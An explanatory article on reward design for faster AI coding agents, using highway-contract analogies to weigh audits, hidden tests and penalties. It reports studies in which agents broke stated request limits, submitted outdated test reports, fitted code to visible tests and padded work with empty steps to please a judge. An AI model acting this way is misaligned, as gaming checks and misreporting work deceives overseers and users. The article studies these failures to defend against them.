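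Weak graders are common in the tasks that people use to test agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks in which agents work through a computer terminal. Leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, using only the task description. The audit measured how many graders an agent could exploit, not how often agents exploit them during normal work.

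### When breaking a rule earns more

In the train puzzles, the grader mistook a bad answer for a good one. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied cases where the work itself may be good but the agent breaks a rule to do it. Each task has at least one acceptable solution that follows the rules, but the best score within the rules is lower than the best score available by breaking them:

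$$\max_{\text{compliant rollouts}} V < \max_{\text{violating rollouts}} V.$$

Here $V$ is the value of a rollout to the agent, based on its task reward. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own processor and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the service doesn't enforce it, and each extra request gets more work done.

Shen trained one version of a small model (4 billion parameters) with the task reward alone, and another with a penalty of 1 for any rollout that broke a rule. The table shows results from 48 attempts by each version at tasks with a limited allowance.

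| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule and beat the best compliant score | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without breaking any rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Someone who inspected only the finished work would prefer the version trained with the task reward alone, because it really did complete more. The fault is in how it did the work, which they couldn't see from the output.

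On another task, training made the work worse. The agent had to repair a product and publish a test report, but it could publish an old report that no longer applied, much as a contractor might submit outdated weld results for a bridge. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the agent did less repair.

Shortcuts can spread, though more slowly, even if they pay off on only a minority of tasks. Shen compared training in which every task rewarded rule-breaking with training in which a quarter of tasks did. After the same amount of training on such tasks, the agent broke the request limit profitably in 81.3% of attempts when every task rewarded it and 18.8% when a quarter did. But the lower rate rose to 97.9% when training continued to 128 updates.

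The penalty worked under favorable conditions. The training system recorded every violation, so the detection probability was 1 and the penalty only had to be larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. Few graders can detect everything an agent does wrong. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, it only partly removed the behavior.

Shen rewarded either output or reported scores, not speed. But a speed reward can create the same conflict if the instructions require a slow test and the grader can't tell whether the agent ran it.

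### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A highway agency can find hidden defects in a road by opening up finished work that has passed inspection. The closest equivalent in software is to ask a program's maintainers whether they would accept code that has passed its tests. METR (2026) did this with code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

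The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three established projects reviewed 296 changes. On average, the share they would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests, according to a summary on daily.dev. Their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main job.

Only some of these defects are hidden. Anyone reading the code can see that it is untidy, but a change that breaks another feature may go unnoticed until a user needs that feature. The figure of one half therefore overstates how often the tests missed a functional fault that a maintainer could find, though maintainers can miss faults too. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. In an earlier review, METR (2025) suggested that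 automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents perform in practice.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that also measures whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines tests hidden from the agent with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the code works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions.

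When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Some of the other 86.6% of its changes may have failed the tests rather than passed them with hidden defects.

These reviews measure the quality of agents' work but don't isolate the effect of any speed reward in their training. To do that, a developer could train the same agent with and without a length penalty, then have maintainers review test-passing changes from both without knowing which agent wrote each one. Suppose the penalty raised the share of those changes with serious faults from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, maintainers would need to review nearly 700 changes from each agent, more than twice as many as METR's four maintainers reviewed in total.

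## Reward designs that protect quality in agents

Developers who want faster agents can adapt most of the terms that protect quality in highway contracts. The table pairs each term with its closest equivalent in training. "Proposal" marks a design that researchers do not appear to have tested.

| Contract term | Training design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus paid only once the road opens | Speed reward only for rollouts the grader accepts | Tested on mathematics and coding |
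| Lower daily rate | Smaller weight on speed | Tested, and unreliable on its own |
| Cap on the bonus | Token allowance, with nothing to gain by going below it | Tested on mathematics |
| Pay factors | A separate reward for each measured quality | Tested on coding |
| Cores from random places | Tests hidden from the agent | In use, but not compared with and without a speed reward |
| Opening up finished work | Deep audits of some accepted rollouts | Tested without a speed reward |
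| Inspectors outside the construction team | A grader that doesn't see time or length | Proposal |
| Hold points | A penalty for a missing check that outweighs any speed bonus | Tested on other rules, without a speed reward |
| Deductions for breaches | Penalties for repeated or empty steps | Tested on coding, without a speed reward |
| Warranty | Later failures fed back into training | In use for reactions within hours, a proposal for later failures |

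### Rewarding speed only after success

Cutting the daily rate looked like the most dependable remedy on roads, but the equivalent in training, reducing the weight on the length reward, is less dependable. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, giving it one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they cut the weight on length to three-quarters or half, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by less than half a percentage point under ordinary group scoring. Only a cut to a quarter made a clear difference. Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly, so the models learned to earn the length reward first, and accuracy dropped early in training.

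Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on the hard problems in AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the 55.4% the model scored before training. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. On four easier tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell by about a point.

The gate helped more when the researchers also changed how they normalized the rewards. The usual method adds the rewards and normalizes the total, so an attempt that earns both points can get the same score as one that earns a single point. GDPO normalizes the correctness and length rewards separately, multiplies each by its weight and then adds them. With the gate and GDPO together, accuracy on AIME reached 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit.

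Separate normalization also makes a small weight more effective at limiting the influence of length. In the earlier example of four correct attempts with tiny length penalties, ordinary normalization gave the shortest attempt a score of +1.34. Normalizing length separately and giving it a weight of 0.1 reduces that score to about +0.13, before GDPO makes a further adjustment across the whole batch.

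In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for programs that compile and run without crashing. On one set of contest problems, the share of programs that failed to compile or crashed fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%. Like a pay factor, the extra reward reduced a fault that the developers could measure.

Even with a success gate, training can discourage good work. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. After a length penalty, the correct answers earn 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones earn nothing. The average is 0.255, so the longest correct answer is below average, and the penalty lowers its normalized score from about +1 to about -0.2. If that answer was long because the model had checked its work, training discourages the checking.

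DRPO avoids this by comparing the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers. It reinforces long correct answers less than short ones, but still reinforces both. A small model trained this way cut its output on school-level problems by 77% and lost 1.1% in performance. The closest competing method cut output by 68% and lost 4.3%.

### Adjusting the price of length

A highway agency fixes the daily rate before work begins. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, describe a method that keeps changing the rate during training until the model meets a token budget. If $B$ is the budget and $L$ is the length of a response, the cost of that response is

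$$c=\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right).$$

The model's reward is $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the current price of length. After each batch of responses, the price changes to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),\,0,\,\Lambda\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length in the batch, $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment, and "clip" keeps the price between zero and a ceiling, $\Lambda$.

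Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it uses 1,200 tokens or 2,000, and 0.9 if it uses 3,000. If the batch averages 2,400 tokens, it is 20% over budget, and with $\eta$ at 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.002. If the average is under budget, $\lambda$ falls, and once it reaches zero, the reward depends only on the task.

The ceiling on the length penalty weight keeps a short wrong answer from scoring higher than a long correct one. With a weight of 3, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens would score -0.5, while a wrong answer within budget would score zero. If no response can exceed 4,000 tokens, a ceiling of 1 prevents this.

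LACONIC stops rewarding answers for getting shorter once they are within the budget, and this proved important. When a variant kept rewarding them, output length collapsed early in training and accuracy dropped sharply. That run partly recovered, but its final model was slightly less accurate than LACONIC's and used 55% more tokens.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC cut a small model's average output on four mathematics tests from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. Average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, compared with 47.2% for Arora and Zanette's method, which used more tokens. Accuracy fell further on AIME, one of the four tests, from 38.8% to 34.8%. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it fell to 28.1%. Liu and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics.

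LACONIC's penalty depends only on length, so it falls whether an agent shortens its output by cutting waste or by dropping checks. The penalty also applies to wrong answers that exceed the length budget, but it stops pushing them to be shorter once they are within the budget.

### Easing off when accuracy falls

ACOER, the reward that Lee and colleagues designed to prevent collapse, responds to accuracy as well as length. Leaving out a separate reward for formatting, a wrong answer earns zero and a correct one earns

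$$R=1+\alpha_t\,g(\ell/B_t),\qquad g(x)=\frac{\ln\!\big(1+5(1-x)\big)}{\ln 6}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer. The budget $B_t$ is 85% of a running average of the lengths of correct answers, with a fixed minimum. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens, the budget is 3,400. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.1, a correct answer of 3,400 tokens earns a reward of 1, and one of 1,700 tokens earns 1.07. The printed formula does not define a reward for answers more than 20% over budget, so the training program must handle those separately.

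The weight on brevity changes according to

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\min(\alpha_{\max},\,1.02\,\alpha_t), & \text{if accuracy has fallen by less than 2 points}\\ \max(\alpha_{\min},\,0.95\,\alpha_t), & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ACOER measures the change in average accuracy over 100 training steps. The weight starts at only 0.02, and one cut undoes between two and three increases, so the weight rises slowly and falls quickly.

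On a set of Olympiad problems, ACOER kept accuracy at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, only two more correct answers out of 30. Training the same model for accuracy alone also raised its AIME score to 33.3%, so the brevity bonus probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

ACOER's weakness for agents is that it relies on the grader to measure accuracy. If agents start skipping a check and the grader misses the resulting defects, measured accuracy stays the same and the pressure to be brief keeps rising. A developer could instead adjust the pressure based on deep audits, but this proposal is untested.

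### Tests the agent can't see

FrogNano's developers hid the grading tests from the agent, but hidden tests are useful only if they check things that the visible ones leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests that checked each feature of a program separately, then graded them on hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

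Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests barely improved the detection of reward hacking on programming problems, while a language model acting as judge detected clear cases very well. Extra tests of the same kind may add little, whereas a judge can spot a table of stored answers by reading the code. Neither finding shows that a judge would notice a missing test for an unusual input.

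Developers also have to remove other routes to the answer, such as an old copy of the fix in the project's history. *The Verification Horizon* reports that this isn't enough, because agents find shortcuts that nobody anticipated, so the developers also penalize the parts of a rollout that match a known shortcut. One shortcut, fitting the code to the visible tests, appeared in 30% of one model's rollouts. Those rollouts solved 51.6% of their tasks, compared with 60.0% for the model overall, so rollouts with the shortcut often failed even by the grader's standard.

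If the same hidden tests determine the reward for many updates, training adapts to them by favoring whatever passes. A developer can replace the tests regularly and keep some out of training altogether to measure whether hidden defects are increasing.

### Where to audit, and what a caught hack should earn

A deep audit can use tests too resource-intensive to run on every rollout. In the audit experiments by Li and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which rollouts the researchers audited. When they audited a third of passing attempts, taking groups in random order, 36% to 52% of attempts late in training were hacks, little better than the 53% without audits. When they started with problems that few attempts had passed, hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps. This order also required about half as many audits, because fewer attempts passed once hacking had declined.

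Group scoring reinforces an uncaught hack most strongly when few other attempts pass. In a group of 16, a hack that is the only attempt to pass gets a normalized score of 3.75. If four attempts pass, each gets 1.68, and if 12 pass, each gets 0.56.

The score for a caught hack also matters. A pass scored 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group has four hacks and 12 honest failures, and an audit catches all four hacks. If caught hacks score 0.5, all 16 scores are equal and the group provides no training signal. If they score -2.5, training discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them had the audit missed them. When audits covered the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the final hacking rate was 46% with a score of 0.5 for caught hacks and 0.04% with a score of -2.5.

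A speed reward could require developers to choose audits differently. Every attempt at an easy task may pass, and normalization then magnifies the reward for the shortest one. Audits that start with the problems few attempts passed would reach such tasks last, even though training may be rewarding skipped checks on them. A developer could instead audit the fastest accepted attempts and a random sample of the rest, though this proposal is also untested.

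### Keeping the grader away from the clock

On the Bay Bridge, weld inspectors had to report to the team in charge of finishing the steel. To avoid a similar conflict, a developer could hide the time and token count from the model that judges the work, and have a separate program add the speed reward afterward. The people who maintain that model could also work outside the team in charge of making the agent cheaper. Neither proposal has been tested.

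The grader also needs enough time and context to judge the work accurately. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether each stage of an agent's work had met its goal. A later review, also by a language model, found that 4.84% of these judgments were wrong. The most common cause was that the judge's input limit of about 16,000 tokens cut off part of the record. A developer who cuts back on grading as well as on the agent's work could reward haste and let more defects through.

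### Checks that speed can't buy off

In training, the equivalent of a hold point is a penalty larger than anything an agent can gain by skipping a required check. The system also has to detect when the agent skips one.

Shen's experiments suggest that penalizing an agent for breaking rules can work without making it too cautious. When the instructions allowed more outside requests, the penalized agent used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts. On 32 new tasks in which the evidence needed for approval changed partway through, it finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents completed all the useful work.

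A required check also has to actually test the work. An agent can run a test program that tests nothing, or repeat the same test to look thorough. Wang and colleagues found the second problem in training when they gave an agent extra reward for each stage of work that met its goal. The agent learned to impress the judge with repeated commands and other empty steps.

They dealt with this by adding guards that can lower a step's reward but never raise it. In a solved task, a step in a successful stage normally earns 1.5, but it earns -1 if it triggers a guard. The guards penalize, among other things, running the same command three times in a row, printing fixed text, waiting for no reason, and rerunning a command when nothing has changed. A program checks these rules, so the agent can't satisfy them by persuading a judge.

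After 30 training steps, the agent with the guards solved 56.0% of problems on SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained without them solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model had before training. The guards therefore saved effort and improved results, but the published comparison doesn't show how much these results would vary between runs.

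Unlike a length penalty, the guards target particular kinds of waste. They can still misfire, for example when an agent reruns an unreliable test for a good reason. They also can't detect when an agent skips a check, so required checks are still necessary.

### Learning from later failures

Cursor's live training, which rewards the model according to users' reactions, works like a very short warranty. Jackson and colleagues note that users usually respond within an hour of an edit. The company also runs standard tests before releasing each new version to check that the model hasn't become worse. The researchers expect feedback on longer tasks to arrive less often but to be clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

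Many software defects take months to appear. When a user reports one, a developer could find the original task, turn the failure into a hidden test and have the current model try the task again. The version that wrote the faulty code may no longer be in use by then, but if the current model makes the same mistake, the developer can penalize it in training. This longer "warranty" is a proposal without published tests, and it would miss defects that nobody reports or traces to the agent.

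### A complete reward

Several of these designs can fit into a single reward. Suppose a coding task requires the agent to run the project's full test suite after its last edit. A record outside the agent's control shows whether it did. The grader then runs its own hidden tests and pays a capped speed bonus:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1, & \text{a required check is missing}\\ 0, & \text{the checks ran but a hidden test fails}\\ 1+0.05\,s, & \text{the checks ran and all hidden tests pass.}\end{cases}$$

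The speed score $s$ is 1 at 10,000 tokens or fewer, falls linearly to 0 at 20,000, and stays at 0 above that. Tokens used for required checks don't count, much as an agency can stop counting days toward a contractor's bonus deadline while the contractor waits for an inspection.

| Rollout | Tokens counted | Required check | Hidden tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16,000 | Ran | Passed | 1.02 |
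| Hasty, skips an optional check | 9,000 | Ran | Passed | 1.05 |
| Hasty, skips the required check | 8,000 | Missing | Not needed | -1 |
| Failed | 12,000 | Ran | Failed | 0 |

The agent can't gain by giving up quickly or skipping the required check, but it can still gain 0.03 by skipping an optional one, such as trying the program on an empty file. Suppose careful rollouts have no serious defects, while one in five hasty rollouts has one. If the hidden tests catch half of those defects, 10% of hasty rollouts earn zero, and hasty rollouts average 0.945. Careful rollouts earn 1.02, so the reward favors care.

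If the hidden tests catch only a tenth of the defects, 2% of hasty rollouts fail. Hasty rollouts then average a reward of 1.029, which is more than careful ones get, even though a fifth of the hasty work is defective. With this bonus, the tests have to catch at least 14% of the defects for careful rollouts to have the higher average reward.

Audits can make up some of the difference. Suppose the developer audits a random 10% of accepted rollouts, finds every defect in them, and changes the reward for the defective ones to -1. The average reward for haste falls to 0.992, below the 1.02 for care. A 10% audit rate failed in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but there a successful hack earned the whole reward for solving the task. Here, haste gains only 0.03, so a smaller expected penalty can outweigh it.

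Normalization can undo this protection. Suppose a group has two careful rollouts that each earn a reward of 1.02 and two hasty ones that each earn 1.05, all accepted. After normalization, the careful rollouts score -1 and the hasty ones +1. Training then discourages the careful rollouts as strongly as it would discourage two wrong answers in a group with two right ones.

In groups like this, training favors haste on average unless the hidden tests reject more than about 37% of hasty rollouts. Without normalization, the threshold is about 3%. A developer using this reward should therefore leave out normalization, as Cursor does, or first discard groups in which every attempt passed, as FrogNano's developers do. Studies have tested several parts of this reward separately, but the complete reward is a proposal and its numbers are illustrative.

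### Letting the user choose the speed

A fixed speed reward builds one balance between speed and care into the model. A user fixing a typo and a user changing payment software may want different balances. Many models therefore have an effort setting, which lets the user ask for more or less reasoning.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model with an effort level for each task and a penalty for each token that falls exponentially as that level rises. If the penalty halved every 25 points, for example, the penalty per token at effort 100 would be an eighth of that at effort 25. Under a simple model of the reward, the length of reasoning that earns the most reward rises linearly with effort, though actual lengths may not.

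Some effort settings give users little control. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that, in the models tested, the setting worked more like an upper limit on the length of reasoning than a way to adjust it. Changing the setting made almost no difference to that length on arithmetic and only a modest difference on longer tasks.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed some that lower effort had solved. On simple tasks that every level could solve, higher effort mostly added cost. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money, because agents took more steps and had to process the growing conversation at each step. Models also couldn't reliably choose the right level from a task's description.

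The study calls effort a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell how much they received or whether it helped. Hidden defects are therefore a problem for effort settings too. A user who chooses low effort can see that the answer arrives sooner but not that the agent skipped a check. A developer could use the same required checks and hidden tests at every effort level and let the setting change only optional work. Users would still control speed, but this proposal hasn't been tested.

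### Where the comparison breaks down

A contractor may avoid a shortcut because it could face a repair bill years later. A model has no money, reputation or professional license to lose. A contractor can also respond to a threat that no agency has ever carried out, whereas a training penalty, however severe, changes a model's weights only if it is applied. The company that sells the agent does have assets and a reputation, so customers could ask it for a warranty or hold back part of its payment.

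An agent in training also tries far more shortcuts than a contractor can, since a contractor builds relatively few roads and risks being caught each time it tries something new. FrogNano's training used 256 rollouts for each update and 200 updates in each of five rounds, or about 256,000 rollouts. A loophole that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 26 times. If it earned a high reward, training would make it more common, even without any plan to cheat.

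In other ways, quality is easier to study in agents than in roads. A developer can train the same agent with and without a bonus, while a state can't build the same bridge twice to compare. The developer can also rerun a task hundreds of times, go back to an earlier version of the model, and audit finished work, which on a highway can require closing the road.

Developers can record every command an agent runs, while a highway inspector sees only part of the work. But even with a complete record, a reviewer will notice a skipped check only if they know the task needed one. If an audit has blind spots, as Li and colleagues warn, training will tend to push the model toward them.
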